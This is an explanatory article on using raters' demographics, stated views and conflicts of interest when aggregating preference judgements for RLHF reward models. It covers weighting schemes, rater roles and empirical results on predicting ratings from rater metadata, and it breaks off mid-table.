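# Using raters' demographics, stated views and conflicts of interest in preference aggregation

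## How raters' judgements train a reward model, and what is recorded about raters

Preference aggregation is the step in training an AI system that combines many people's judgements of its outputs into one training signal. These people are raters, though many papers call them annotators or labelers. They differ in background and opinion, and some stand to gain or lose from the answer they are judging. Developers can learn some of this by asking them, but the usual training methods ignore this information and count every rater's judgement equally. Researchers in several fields have proposed ways to use it, and disagree about whether doing so makes the result more accurate, fairer or merely easier to manipulate.

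### From comparisons to a reward model

The question arises mainly in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique that became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it in three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Next, they collect comparisons, in which a rater reads a prompt with two answers and marks the better one, and use them to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. Finally, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Raters never see most of these answers, so the finished system is shaped by whatever the reward model has learned about their preferences, right or wrong.

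RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Where a program can check an answer, as in mathematics, developers train the model on the results of those checks. Language models also make some of the comparisons that people used to make. Lambert reports that these synthetic comparisons work about as well as human ones in academic research, but that leading developers still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

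Most reward models rest on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a rater preferring one answer to another depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))]

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Adding the same constant to every score does not change these probabilities. Training adjusts the scores to reduce a penalty, which for each choice a rater made is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave that choice. If many raters compare the same two answers and a share p of them choose A, the total penalty is smallest when A's score minus B's equals ln(p/(1−p)), the logarithm of the odds. Some interfaces also ask how strongly the rater prefers the chosen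 answer. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, but Lambert notes that developers commonly record only which answer won.

### What pooling and majority voting assume

The formula contains no term for the rater, so pooling all comparisons into one Bradley-Terry model treats raters as identical and every comparison as an independent sample from the same distribution, as *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) notes. Very different groups of raters can then look the same. If 62 of 100 raters choose A, perhaps all of them lean slightly towards A, or perhaps one group firmly prefers A and a smaller one firmly prefers B. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a result by Qin and colleagues that pairwise comparisons alone cannot recover how preferences vary across a mixed group of raters; raters would have to rank three or more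 answers. Knowing which group each rater belongs to would also distinguish the two cases.

A majority vote discards more information than pooling, because it replaces the 62 and the 38 with the single label "A". Training a reward model on this label alone keeps widening the gap between the two scores, since a wider gap always lowers the penalty, until other data or a deliberate limit on the scores stops it. Pooling preserves the minority's influence by making the gap narrower. A majority vote makes sense if each item has one correct label and most raters can find it. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of over 110 works on disagreement between raters, reports that it fails on complex tasks where the real experts are outnumbered and on ambiguous items with more than one valid reading.

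Statisticians have long had ways to relax the assumption that raters are identical. One is to correct for how each person uses the rating scale. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, argues that a pooled model fits an average rater who matches no actual one. Raj used PRISM, a public dataset of ratings from about 1,500 people in 75 countries, and fitted a separate straight-line correction for each of 1,394 raters, pulling it towards the average when a rater had little data. The typical error in predicting a rater's score on a 100-point scale fell from 25.5 to 23.3 points. However, this kind of correction cannot represent one person preferring A and another preferring B, because it stretches or shifts scores without changing their order (provided its slope is positive, as it was for all but one rater).

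The second approach lets raters differ in reliability. One model used in *Aggregate-then-Calibrate* multiplies the score gap by a separate factor for each rater, so that raters whose choices closely follow the shared scores count for more and erratic raters count for less. Because the scores are the same for everyone, the model treats a rater who consistently prefers B where most people prefer A as unreliable, though that rater may want something different.

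### Perspectivism

Some researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds software for human language, hold that disagreement between raters can be information worth keeping. This position is called perspectivism. The older view, that disagreement is error, underlies a classic 1979 method by Dawid and Skene, which estimates each rater's error rate together with the one true label presumed to lie behind the ratings. Xu and Jurgens trace early criticism of this view to Aroyo and Welty, who questioned in 2015 whether crowdsourced labelling tasks have a single truth. *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Basile, Cabitza and colleagues, 2021) named the position and described two versions of it. Under weak perspectivism, researchers collect labels from many raters but reduce them to one per item before training, for instance by a weighted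 vote. Under strong perspectivism, they keep all the labels through training or evaluation.

Basile and colleagues say the simplest way to do the latter is to include each item in the training data once for every label a rater gave it, paired with that label. Pooled reward modelling already does something very close to this, because every comparison enters the penalty separately. However, it loses the link between a comparison and the person who made it.

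Basile and colleagues extend their argument beyond matters of taste, citing a study of the grading of ovarian cancer slides in which agreement between raters reached only 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022), in *CrowdWorkSheets*, argue that experience can be a form of expertise. They compare treating online raters as interchangeable to piecework in manufacturing, and cite a project on Twitter images from gang-involved young people in Chicago. Raters with ties to the community labelled the images very differently from graduate students of social work, even though the students had trained for the task.

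Some disagreement is still noise. Xu and Jurgens cite work in which raters contradicted themselves about a quarter of the time across four language tasks. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many RLHF ratings do not express preferences at all, since people answer questions on which they have no opinion or form one on the spot. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points out of 100. Keeping every judgement is therefore no safer a default than taking a vote. Developers need some basis for deciding which differences to preserve, and facts about the raters could provide one.

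### Three kinds of metadata and three ways to use them

Rater metadata are recorded facts about a rater, as distinct from the ratings they give. A demographic attribute is a social category that the rater reports, such as age, gender, ethnicity or country. A stated stance is an opinion, attitude or political position that the rater declares in a questionnaire or in their own words. An interest is a personal, financial or professional stake that the rater has in the matter. Raters who match on one of these may differ on another. For example, two people of the same age and city may take opposite stances on a policy, and only one of two people who share a stance may earn money from the policy.

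A developer who holds such metadata can use them in three ways.

- Reweighting changes how much each rater or group counts in a single aggregate. Dropping a rater is the extreme case, with a weight of zero.
- Splitting means training a separate reward model for each group of raters.
- Conditioning means giving one reward model information about a rater as an input, so that its score depends on whose judgement it is predicting.

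Reweighting still produces one score for each answer. The other two methods produce several, so developers must also choose which one to use to train the language model, and that choice can matter as much as the choice of method.

### One set of ratings, four results

A hypothetical example illustrates the effect, using a question about car-free streets adapted from Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*. A user asks a chatbot what a city should do about traffic in its centre. Answer A recommends keeping cars in the centre, and answer B recommends going car-free. A developer asks 100 raters to compare the answers. Seventy say they oppose car-free streets, and 56 of them (80%) choose A. The other 30 say they support car-free streets, and 6 of them (20%) choose A. The developer also learns that 20 of the opponents own car parks. All 20 owners choose A, as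 do 36 of the other 50 opponents (72%).

Wu and Bodhwani write the overall share for an answer as a weighted sum of the shares in non-overlapping groups. The example has three such groups, and every aggregation method that gives a single score amounts to a choice of weights for them.

| Rule | Weight: owners | Weight: other opponents | Weight: supporters | Share for A | Reward gap, A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
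| Pool everyone | 20% | 50% | 30% | 62% | 0.49 |
| Weight both sides equally | 14.3% | 35.7% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Drop the owners | 0% | 62.5% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 0.10 |
| Drop the owners, then weight both sides equally | 0% | 50% | 50% | 46% | −0.16 |

The pooled gap is ln(0.62/0.38), or about 0.49, and the other gaps are calculated the same way. With the same ratings, A wins clearly under the first rule, ties under the second, wins narrowly under the third and loses under the fourth.

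Small gaps like these can have large effects because the last step of RLHF magnifies them. This step trains the language model to favour the higher-scoring answer, usually with a penalty for moving away from its starting point. With the standard form of that penalty, fully optimised training multiplies the odds of A against B by exp(gap/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1 and the model began with even odds, the pooled gap multiplies the odds by more than 130, and the chatbot recommends keeping cars over 99% of the time, although 38% of the raters preferred the other answer. Under the fourth rule, it recommends going car-free about 83% of the time.

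Pooling, in the first row, weights each group by how many of its members the developer recruited, so it isn't a neutral baseline for the other rows. If the developer had happened to hire 50 opponents and 50 supporters with the same voting habits, pooling would have produced a tie. A drawback of equal weighting is that each supporter counts for 2.3 times as much as each opponent. The right weights depend on whose preferences the reward model is supposed to reflect, which can't be determined from the ratings.

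Splitting by stance would give two reward models with opposite gaps, 1.39 for the opponents and −1.39 for the supporters. A conditioned model, which takes the stance as input, could learn the same two gaps. The two methods are equivalent on a single question, but over many questions a conditioned model can learn what the groups have in common once, while separate models each have to learn it.

### How often anyone publishes such information

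All three operations need metadata about individual raters, and published work seldom includes much of it. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence. It covers 2,667 human rating tasks in 1,603 papers published from 2018 to 2025 at the main NLP conferences and in one journal. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, extracted what each paper reports about its raters. The rates below combine the study's counts for the two halves of the period.

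| What the paper reports | Tasks | Share of all tasks | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 1,064 | 39.9% | 22.2% | 47.0% |
| Country of residence | 371 | 13.9% | 11.9% | 14.7% |
| Gender | 165 | 6.2% | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| Age | 144 | 5.4% | 0.8% | 7.3% |
| Country of origin | 60 | 2.2% | 0.5% | 2.9% |
| Political orientation | 15 | 0.6% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| Authors acted as the raters | 251 | 9.4% | 6.7% | 10.5% |

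The figure for education is inflated, because the extraction rules count education as reported whenever a paper describes its raters as experts. The figure for residence is also generous, because the rules accept indirect hints such as employment at an American university. The search terms favoured papers that emphasise human rating, so Kunilovskaya and colleagues warn that their figures may overstate reporting rates across the field. The extraction seems reasonably accurate. On 72 tasks that people had coded by hand, the model's coding matched the final human coding about as well as individual human coders matched one another. None of those tasks reported political orientation, so the test gives little evidence of how well the model extracts it.

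Reporting of rater metadata is increasing from a very low base. Political orientation, the only category in the audit that resembles a stated stance, is reported for only 15 of 2,667 tasks. Papers on subjective matters such as hate speech and political stance report demographics somewhat more often than others, but their reporting is no better overall. Methods that preserve or weight disagreement are about as rare as the metadata. The audit found 14 tasks that kept the labels as a distribution and 5 that used a weighted vote, compared with 336 that used a majority vote. Researchers may have asked raters for details that they did not report. Kunilovskaya and colleagues caution that calls for better reporting should not lead anyone to collect sensitive details unnecessarily.

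The audit covers NLP research in general, and most of its tasks don't involve reward models. Even less is documented about raters in commercial RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), a paper that shares its main title with Lambert's book, recounts what OpenAI disclosed about InstructGPT, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and sent them a voluntary, anonymous survey, in which 52.6% identified as Southeast Asian and 31.6% as white. An anonymous survey can describe a pool of raters, but its answers can't be linked to each rater's comparisons, as reweighting, splitting and conditioning all require. Google has disclosed less. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of developers' documents, the first Gemini report mentions considering gender presentation, age, race and ethnicity in some data collection, but doesn't make clear whether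 that includes preference data. PRISM is an exception among public datasets because it gives each rater a stable identifier and records demographics and political orientation.

Of the three kinds of information about raters, their interests are the least documented. None of the 26 categories in the audit by Kunilovskaya and colleagues covers a rater's financial or professional stake in what they judge. The closest is authorship, because researchers who rate material for their own paper may care how the ratings turn out. Researchers rated material for their own papers in at least 251 tasks, and Kunilovskaya and colleagues suspect that papers evaluating model output often don't report this.

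## What raters' judgements are for: three roles

Whether a rater's stance or interest should affect the aggregate depends on what the developer wants the ratings for. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles. Raters may extend the designers' own judgement, supply evidence, or exercise authority on behalf of a wider population. Coyne argues that developers seldom make clear which role they intend.

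### Extension, evidence and authority

In the extension role, raters stand in for designers who don't have time to judge every output. They should answer as the designers would, and the designers can overrule any answer they disagree with.

In the evidence role, raters know something the designers don't, so designers who disagree with them have a reason to reconsider. Their judgements may be evidence about a fact, such as whether a drug dosage is correct, or about a community's views, such as whether its members find a phrase offensive.

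In the authority role, raters' choices count because of whom the raters represent, even if the designers think the choices are wrong. Coyne compares such raters to a small legislature. A lone contractor has no such authority, but a group can acquire it if it is a random or representative sample of the population and the developer agrees to be bound by its choices. One objection is that the developer still hires the raters and writes the questions. Coyne replies that governments also create agencies and then let them decide independently.

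*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) similarly separates the question of whether a system pursues the right objectives from the question of what gives anyone the right to set them. Its example is social media, where the public kept questioning a few firms' power over online speech even as the platforms' systems improved.

Ratings used as evidence about preferences are easy to confuse with ratings that carry authority, because a developer might ask the same people the same question in both cases. A developer who wants evidence can discard the ratings once a better survey is available. But if the raters hold authority, the survey can't replace their ratings, just as an accurate opinion poll can't replace an election.

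### What each role implies for a rater's stance

The table summarises Coyne's recommendations for each role. Its last column adds what they imply for a rater's stance.

| Role | Whom to select | What to ask | How to check the ratings | How to combine them | The rater's stance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers do | Which answer fits company policy | Against the designers' own labels, or by agreement between raters | Usually one label per item | Irrelevant, unless it pulls the rater away from the designers' view |
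| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Whether the answer is true, given what the rater knows | By agreement between raters | Usually one label per item | A possible bias to correct |
| Evidence about preferences | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | What the community would think | Neither of these checks fits | The share of raters giving each answer | Part of what the developer is measuring |
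| Authority | A random, representative sample | Whether the system should produce the answer | Neither of these checks fits | Majority rule as a starting point, subject to moral argument | Something to represent |

In the car-free example, 62 of 100 raters chose answer A (keep cars) over answer B (go car-free). The pool had 70 opponents of car-free streets, 20 of them car park owners, and 30 supporters.

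Suppose first that the raters are extending the designers' judgement, and company policy is to follow the city's official transport plan, which is car-free. Then B is the right answer and 62 raters made a mistake. The designers can correct the labels, and retrain or drop the raters who err most often. They don't need to know anyone's stance, because they can find the errors by comparing the ratings with their own labels.

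Now suppose the developer wants to know which answer describes the effects on traffic more accurately. The usual argument for trusting a majority on such a question is Condorcet's jury theorem, which holds that if voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a large enough majority is almost certainly right. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, point out that real voters almost never meet these conditions. The raters in the example plainly let their stance guide them, so the developer should correct for it. Suppose that, on past questions with known answers, raters chose the answer that suited their stance 90% of the time when it was right and 70% of the time when it was wrong. A vote that suits the rater's stance then multiplies the odds in favour of the chosen answer by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3. A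 vote against the rater's stance multiplies them by 0.3/0.1, or 3. A leads by 56 to 24 among votes that suit the rater's stance, but B leads by 14 to 6 among votes that go against it. If the votes are otherwise independent and the developer began with even odds, B is about twice as likely as A to be more accurate, despite A's majority.

If the developer wants to know what the city's residents prefer, it shouldn't correct for stance in this way, because residents' stances are part of what they prefer. It should instead weight each group by its share of the population. If 1% of residents own car parks, 54% are other opponents and 45% are supporters, A gets just under 49%. The owners still count, but they make up 1% of the total instead of 20%.

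In the authority role, a vote of 62 to 38 would settle the matter for A, even if the designers thought B was better. But a random sample of residents would hardly ever include 20 car park owners, so this group has no claim to authority. Coyne also notes that majority rule is easier to defend when people vote on many issues, since those who lose one vote may win others. That defence would be weaker if supporters of car-free streets lost every time.

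### Diverse and proportional pools

Coyne distinguishes diverse rater pools from representative ones, though developers often use the terms interchangeably. A diverse pool contains a wide range of relevant differences, while a representative, or proportional, pool contains each group at roughly its share of the population. If a group makes up 2% of the population, a proportional pool of 100 raters would include about two of its members, and a random draw of 100 would include none 13% of the time. A diverse pool might deliberately include 20.

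Designers who want raters to extend their own judgement need neither a proportional nor a diverse pool, and Coyne expects such raters to resemble the designers. Evidence about a community's preferences should come from a proportional pool. Diversity matters more for evidence about harm, because people in different situations may notice different harms. Raters' authority depends on proportional selection, though Coyne allows that small minorities may deserve more influence than their numbers give them. A developer can still use a diverse pool to estimate preferences by weighting the ratings. In the example, each of the 20 raters would then count for about a twelfth as much as each of the others.

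Proportional pools are hard to achieve. OpenAI reported that, for legal reasons, it couldn't hire contractors on demographic criteria, so it asked candidates which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) estimates that capturing a representative range of beliefs about a single item takes dozens of raters, if not hundreds. OpenAI collected only one contractor's judgement for most InstructGPT comparisons.

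### How existing pipelines fit the scheme

Coyne classifies published training pipelines mainly by how their designers describe and justify them. The clearest example of extension is InstructGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences", because they wrote the instructions and answered raters' questions about difficult cases. They also selected raters partly by how often the raters agreed with them on flagging sensitive text and on comparisons, with a flexible cutoff of 75%.

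But the quoted remark is only one of four caveats. The other three are that the model also reflects the raters, who agreed with one another about 73% of the time, that it reflects the customers who supplied the prompts, and that these customers don't represent everyone the model affects. The researchers said they were not claiming that they, their raters or their customers were the right source of preferences. They also suggested giving more weight to raters from a minority group when a text particularly affects that group, which makes little sense if raters are only standing in for the designers.

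Coyne's main example of using raters' judgements as evidence is Anthropic's early work, which *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes. Anthropic largely let raters decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, hoping to benefit from "the 'wisdom of the crowd'". It chose raters for the quality of their conversations with the model and didn't filter them by agreement with researchers, even though the two groups agreed only about 63% of the time. But the crowd was small early in the project, when about 20 people produced roughly 80% of the data. Anthropic didn't check ratings against its own labels, partly because this was hard to do for open-ended conversations. It also guided raters' judgement to some extent, with detailed instructions that called one sample answer "terrible" and told raters never to reward such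 behaviour.

Coyne also places a 2022 DeepMind paper by Glaese and colleagues in the evidence role, because its raters judged whether answers broke specific rules, such as one against giving financial advice. Whether an answer breaks a rule may be a factual question, but DeepMind chose the rules, so the raters' role seems at least as close to extension.

Coyne's main example of the authority role is jury learning, in which a developer specifies which groups of raters decide each case, and in what proportions. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Jury Learning* that no classifier can satisfy everyone, so "we have to make a choice". Jury learning fits the authority role because the result depends on who the jurors are, but it fits Coyne's own conditions less well because the developer picks the jury and can keep changing it. Gordon and colleagues suggest giving women and Black jurors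 a central place in judging toxic comments because harassers often target them. This selection is neither random nor proportional, and it could equally be a way of gathering better evidence about harm.

These cases suggest that the roles describe individual design choices better than whole pipelines. Some projects also don't specify which role the ratings play. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a dataset for which 3,603 raters in five countries ranked answers by their own preferences, values and interests rather than by an external standard. That rules out extension, but the ratings could be either evidence about preferences or an exercise of authority.

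### What goes wrong when roles are mixed

Coyne thinks some of the roles can be combined. Raters can supply evidence and hold authority at once, as juries do in the philosopher David Estlund's account. People have reason to accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to find the truth and because their members are chosen at random. Authority and extension are incompatible, since selecting or overruling raters to match the designers destroys the raters' independence. Extension and evidence usually conflict too, unless the designers want raters to track a fact or the community's view.

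Mixing roles carelessly can lead to what Coyne calls self-defeat, in which one part of a pipeline undermines another. For example, a developer might recruit raters to reflect community standards and then dismiss those who disagree with the designers. Coyne finds milder cases in both main pipelines. Anthropic discussed difficult cases with its raters on Slack, which diluted their independent judgement. OpenAI asked candidates how well they could recognise text that would offend particular groups, which seems more relevant to evidence than to extension. The OpenAI case may be harmless, since the designers may have wanted raters who could recognise what those groups find offensive.

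Fragmentation is a form of self-defeat that results from vague instructions. If raters don't know which role they have, some will guess what the company wants, others will report community standards, and others will give their own opinions. The reward model is then trained on a mixture that can't be interpreted. Coyne's example is OpenAI's instruction to make sure that outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless". This is somewhat unfair to OpenAI, whose instructions for the final evaluations also defined each term, gave examples and explained how to make trade-offs. All 19 raters who answered a survey agreed that the instructions were clear, though they may still have interpreted them differently. Coyne's criticism applies better to Anthropic's data. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), an audit of that data, found no clear guidelines on what counted as harmless. Most raters who tried to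 provoke harmful answers took "harmful" to mean racist, violent or illegal, but some asked innocuous questions, such as whether time only flows forward.

In an experiment on rater instructions, Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 raters into three groups and had each group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| What raters received | Average agreement | Agreement beyond chance (Fleiss' kappa; 1 is perfect) |
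|---|---|---|
| A question about their personal feelings | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A question about criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| The same question about criteria, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Raters given a short definition disagreed as much as those asked for their personal feelings, and on much the same posts. This suggests that raters fall back on their own views when a developer asks them to apply a standard but barely explains it. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) also found, in *Judging facts, judging norms*, that people label the same item differently when asked a factual question about it than when asked whether it violates a rule.

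Payment may instead push raters towards extension. One participant in *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023), a study of raters labelling misogynistic tweets, said of whoever commissions the work, "it's whatever you want, you're paying for it". A developer who wants independent judgement therefore has to ask for it explicitly. Díaz and colleagues recommend that developers document which perspectives they want raters to bring, since raters should draw on their lived experience for some tasks and set it aside for others.

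Coyne is most concerned about misattribution, in which a developer's public description of its pipeline doesn't match the design. For example, a company might remove the raters who disagreed with its staff, then claim that representatives of the public decided how its chatbot should behave. The company would then appear to share responsibility for any harm while keeping nearly all the control.

### Choosing a role and dividing the task

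Coyne chooses a role mainly by the kind of standard that applies. If there is a fact of the matter, raters should normally provide evidence about it. If a community's views make an answer right or wrong, as with offensiveness, raters should provide evidence about those views. If reasonable people persistently disagree and nothing settles the matter, either extension or authority may be appropriate. Coyne also argues that a company's legitimate interest in how its own product speaks favours extension for matters of style, and that extension makes it clear who is responsible for harm. But extension leaves important decisions to a few unelected designers, so Coyne favours authority where decisions have a large impact on the public.

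A single answer can raise several of these questions, so Coyne recommends dividing rating tasks by dimension, with separate raters, instructions and aggregation rules where necessary. *Safe RLHF* (2023) offers some support. Raters agreed on 69.0% of comparisons when judging helpfulness alone and 66.5% when judging safety alone, compared with 61.7% when they gave one overall preference. This suggests that the separate questions were clearer, but it doesn't show that the raters had the right role, since Coyne says high agreement isn't a goal when raters represent a divided public. Coyne acknowledges that the developer must still decide how much each dimension counts when they conflict, and says the same three roles apply to that decision.

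Röttger and colleagues offer an alternative with two categories. In prescriptive labelling, which is close to extension, raters apply one belief set out in guidelines. In descriptive labelling, which is close to evidence about preferences, they report their own beliefs. This scheme is easier to apply, and their experiment shows that a developer can move raters from one mode to the other. But the scheme doesn't separate a survey of people's opinions from a decision that binds the developer.

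Steingrüber and Baum raise a deeper objection to the authority role. They see RLHF as a technique for putting standards into a model, and argue that choosing those standards is a separate problem. Experts or the public could choose them first, and raters would then apply them. On this view, a democratic process doesn't require raters to hold any authority, and the stances that matter are those of the people who set the standards. This works best when the standards are detailed. Where they leave gaps, raters have to decide for themselves, so who the raters are matters again.

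### A hard case: is a political answer fair?

Coyne assigns politically controversial questions to the authority role, such as whether a chatbot should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. Who won is a matter of fact, but Coyne argues that the public should have a say in whether the chatbot refuses to state it.

Fairness in political answers is harder to rate, because "fair" can mean several things. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that political neutrality has no clear definition, and so neither does political bias. If so, fairness ratings can't all be evidence of a single fact, but they can still be evidence of how people perceive an answer. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) cites a user study in which people preferred more neutral answers and, on US topics, perceived a leftward slant in many models.

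It helps to divide the rating task into separate questions. Suppose raters are judging an answer about car-free streets. They might be asked whether its traffic figures are correct, which is a factual question on which a rater's stance may bias their judgement. They might also be asked whether it states each side's case well. This is partly factual too, but here stance can be a qualification, since a side's supporters may be the first to notice that the answer omits their best argument. If the question is whether people consider the answer fair, it is about perceptions, so the developer needs to hear from both sides.

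Even with complete evidence about perceptions, someone would have to decide how to combine them. Suppose 90% of opponents but only 20% of supporters consider one answer fair, while 65% of each side consider another fair. Among the 70 opponents and 30 supporters in the example, the first answer wins by 69% to 65% overall. If the developer instead scores each answer by the side that likes it less, the second wins by 65% to 20%. More fairness ratings can't determine which rule is right, because the rules rest on different ideas of what fairness requires. The case for giving authority to representatives of the public is strongest for this choice. Steingrüber and Baum describe a compromise in which the public identifies the relevant considerations and experts add any it has missed, or the two groups handle different steps of the decision.

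## How well demographics, stated attitudes and past ratings predict a rater's judgement

Correcting for a rater's stance, or giving a group its share of the vote, changes the result only if the groups judge differently. If opponents and supporters of car-free streets had chosen answer A equally often, every weighting of the two sides would have given the same result. To measure how much rater metadata help predict ratings, researchers usually train a model to predict how a particular rater will judge a particular text, with and without the metadata. Most of these experiments use ratings of offensive or hateful language. Few use comparisons of chatbot answers, so applying the results to reward models relies mainly on analogy.

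### Baseline, group shift and residual

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, split a rating into three parts:

rating = item baseline + group shift + individual residual

The baseline is the average judgement a broad pool of people would give the item. The group shift is the difference between that baseline and the average judgement of people with the rater's demographic profile, so a group can be stricter than average about one text and more lenient about another. The residual is the rest of the rater's judgement, which can come from personal taste, past experience or a careless click. Residuals average zero within each group.

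The same split works for stance. In the car-free example, if a choice of A scores 1 and a choice of B scores 0, the baseline is 0.62. Opponents average 0.80, a shift of +0.18, and supporters average 0.20, a shift of −0.42. An opponent who chooses B has a residual of −0.80. The total variance of the choices is 0.236. The difference between the two sides accounts for 0.076 of this (32%), and the residuals account for the other 0.160.

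Averaging over raters changes this balance. Suppose the residuals are independent and each has variance σ². The sum of n residuals then has variance nσ². Dividing the sum by n to get the average divides its variance by n², which leaves σ²/n. The group shift doesn't shrink, because every member of the group shares it. When a model predicts the average rating of n people from a group, its expected squared error is therefore

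squared error on the baseline and shift + σ²/n

Metadata can reduce only the first term. A model that ignores stance and predicts 0.62 for everyone has an expected squared error of 0.192 on a single opponent's choice. Using stance lowers this to 0.160, a reduction of 17%. For the average of 25 opponents' choices, using stance lowers the error from 0.039 to 0.006, a reduction of 84%. Stance removes about the same amount of error in both cases, but the percentage is larger in the second because averaging leaves much less noise.

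This argument holds only if the residuals are independent. If the developer recruited all 25 opponents through an association of car park owners, they would share a bias towards A that averaging couldn't remove.

### Learning about individuals instead of groups

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested whether group membership helps a model predict individual ratings. They used 5,002 American raters' 111,780 judgements of whether online comments were toxic. Their baseline was a small language model with a separate output layer for each rater. A second version added a layer shared by everyone in the same group, with separate experiments for gender, age, education and sexual orientation. A third version kept these extra layers but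 assigned raters to groups at random, to check whether any improvement came just from having a larger model.

The group layers made no significant difference for any group. For women, the three versions scored 62.2, 62.3 and 62.4 on macro-F1, an accuracy measure that weights every label equally and has a maximum of 100. For men, they scored 68.0, 67.7 and 67.6. But the baseline had already learned from each rater's own judgements, about 22 per rater on average. The experiment therefore shows that a single demographic attribute adds little when a model has already learned from a rater's past judgements, but not whether demographics help when there are none to learn from.

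Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) also tested that case in *Beyond Demographics*. They combined five datasets in which 2,614 raters had judged the intimacy, offensiveness, politeness or sentiment of texts, or the safety of chatbot conversations. They trained Llama 3 8B, an open-weight language model, with the same kind of output layer that reward models use. Some versions of the model received only the text, while others also received the rater's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an identification number for the rater, or both.

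When the model had been trained on other ratings by the same people, demographics improved its predictions on all five tasks. Raters' identification numbers improved them much more, and adding demographics to the numbers brought no further gain. When the test raters were new, neither demographics nor identification numbers helped noticeably. The model could learn nothing from a new rater's number, but demographics should have helped if it had learned how different groups rate.

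The explanation is that some combinations of attributes identified individual raters. The model improved most on raters whose combination was unique, and hardly at all on raters with common combinations. For the first group, the model had learned each person's habits. Developers who test a demographic reward model only on raters from its training data could easily mistake this improvement for knowledge about groups.

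Other researchers have found that demographics do help, including Fleisig and colleagues in 2023. Cai and Zafarani (2026), in *When Does Demographic Information Help?*, suggest that the answer depends on the data and the model. They used a hate speech dataset with 11,143 raters and divided it into training and test sets in 1,400 random ways, always testing on new comments and new raters. Demographics tended to help more when:

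- raters agreed more about the training comments (the correlation between disagreement in training and the gain was −0.32)
- raters disagreed more about the test comments (correlation 0.26)
- there was more training data
- more of the demographic combinations in the test set had also appeared in training.

Cai and Zafarani reason that a model can learn a clear pattern when there is agreement in the training data, and that demographics can explain some of the disagreement in the test data. In the most favourable of four illustrative cases, demographics raised the model's AUC from 64.7 to 66.0. AUC is the chance, in per cent, that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 50. Shuffling the demographics among raters lowered the score to 64.5, so the gain depended on matching each rater with their own attributes. Demographics brought no gain in two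 less favourable cases with the same dataset. Models can therefore learn something about groups that carries over to new raters, but the benefit is small and does not always appear.

The dataset originally had three labels, "hateful", "not hateful" and "unclear". When Cai and Zafarani removed the unclear cases, most of the measured disagreement disappeared, and the amount left in the test set no longer predicted how much demographics would help. Preference datasets that record only which answer won may lose similar information about borderline cases.

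Cai and Zafarani gave three language models information about the rater, without training them on ratings, and tested each on two datasets. The information lowered AUC in five of the six tests, by up to 8.1 points. They had more success with a model that first made a prediction from the text, then used demographics to adjust it mainly when the prediction was uncertain. This raised AUC by 0.2 to 0.3 points on the first dataset and by 2.3 to 4.2 points on a smaller one.

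### Clearer gains for groups and populations

Wang and colleagues argue that tests on individual ratings underestimate the predictive value of demographics, for the reason given by the σ²/n formula. They compared predictions for individuals, groups and whole rater pools on three datasets of offensive or unsafe text: DICES (81 ratings per item on average), D3CODE (33 ratings per item, from raters in 21 countries) and POPQUORN (9 ratings per item). They prompted nine language models and trained four smaller ones. Each model judged the text alone, with the rater's demographic profile, and with the profile after writing out how people like this rater might react.

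The table gives averages over all datasets and models. F1, which has a maximum of 1, here measures how well a model identifies the texts that a rater finds offensive. The squared errors compare the predicted and actual shares of raters who find a text offensive.

| Models | Information used | Individuals: F1 (higher is better) | Groups: squared error (lower is better) | Whole pool: squared error (lower is better) |
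|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | Text only | 0.410 | 0.263 | 0.191 |
| Prompted | Text and profile | 0.414 | 0.230 | 0.132 |
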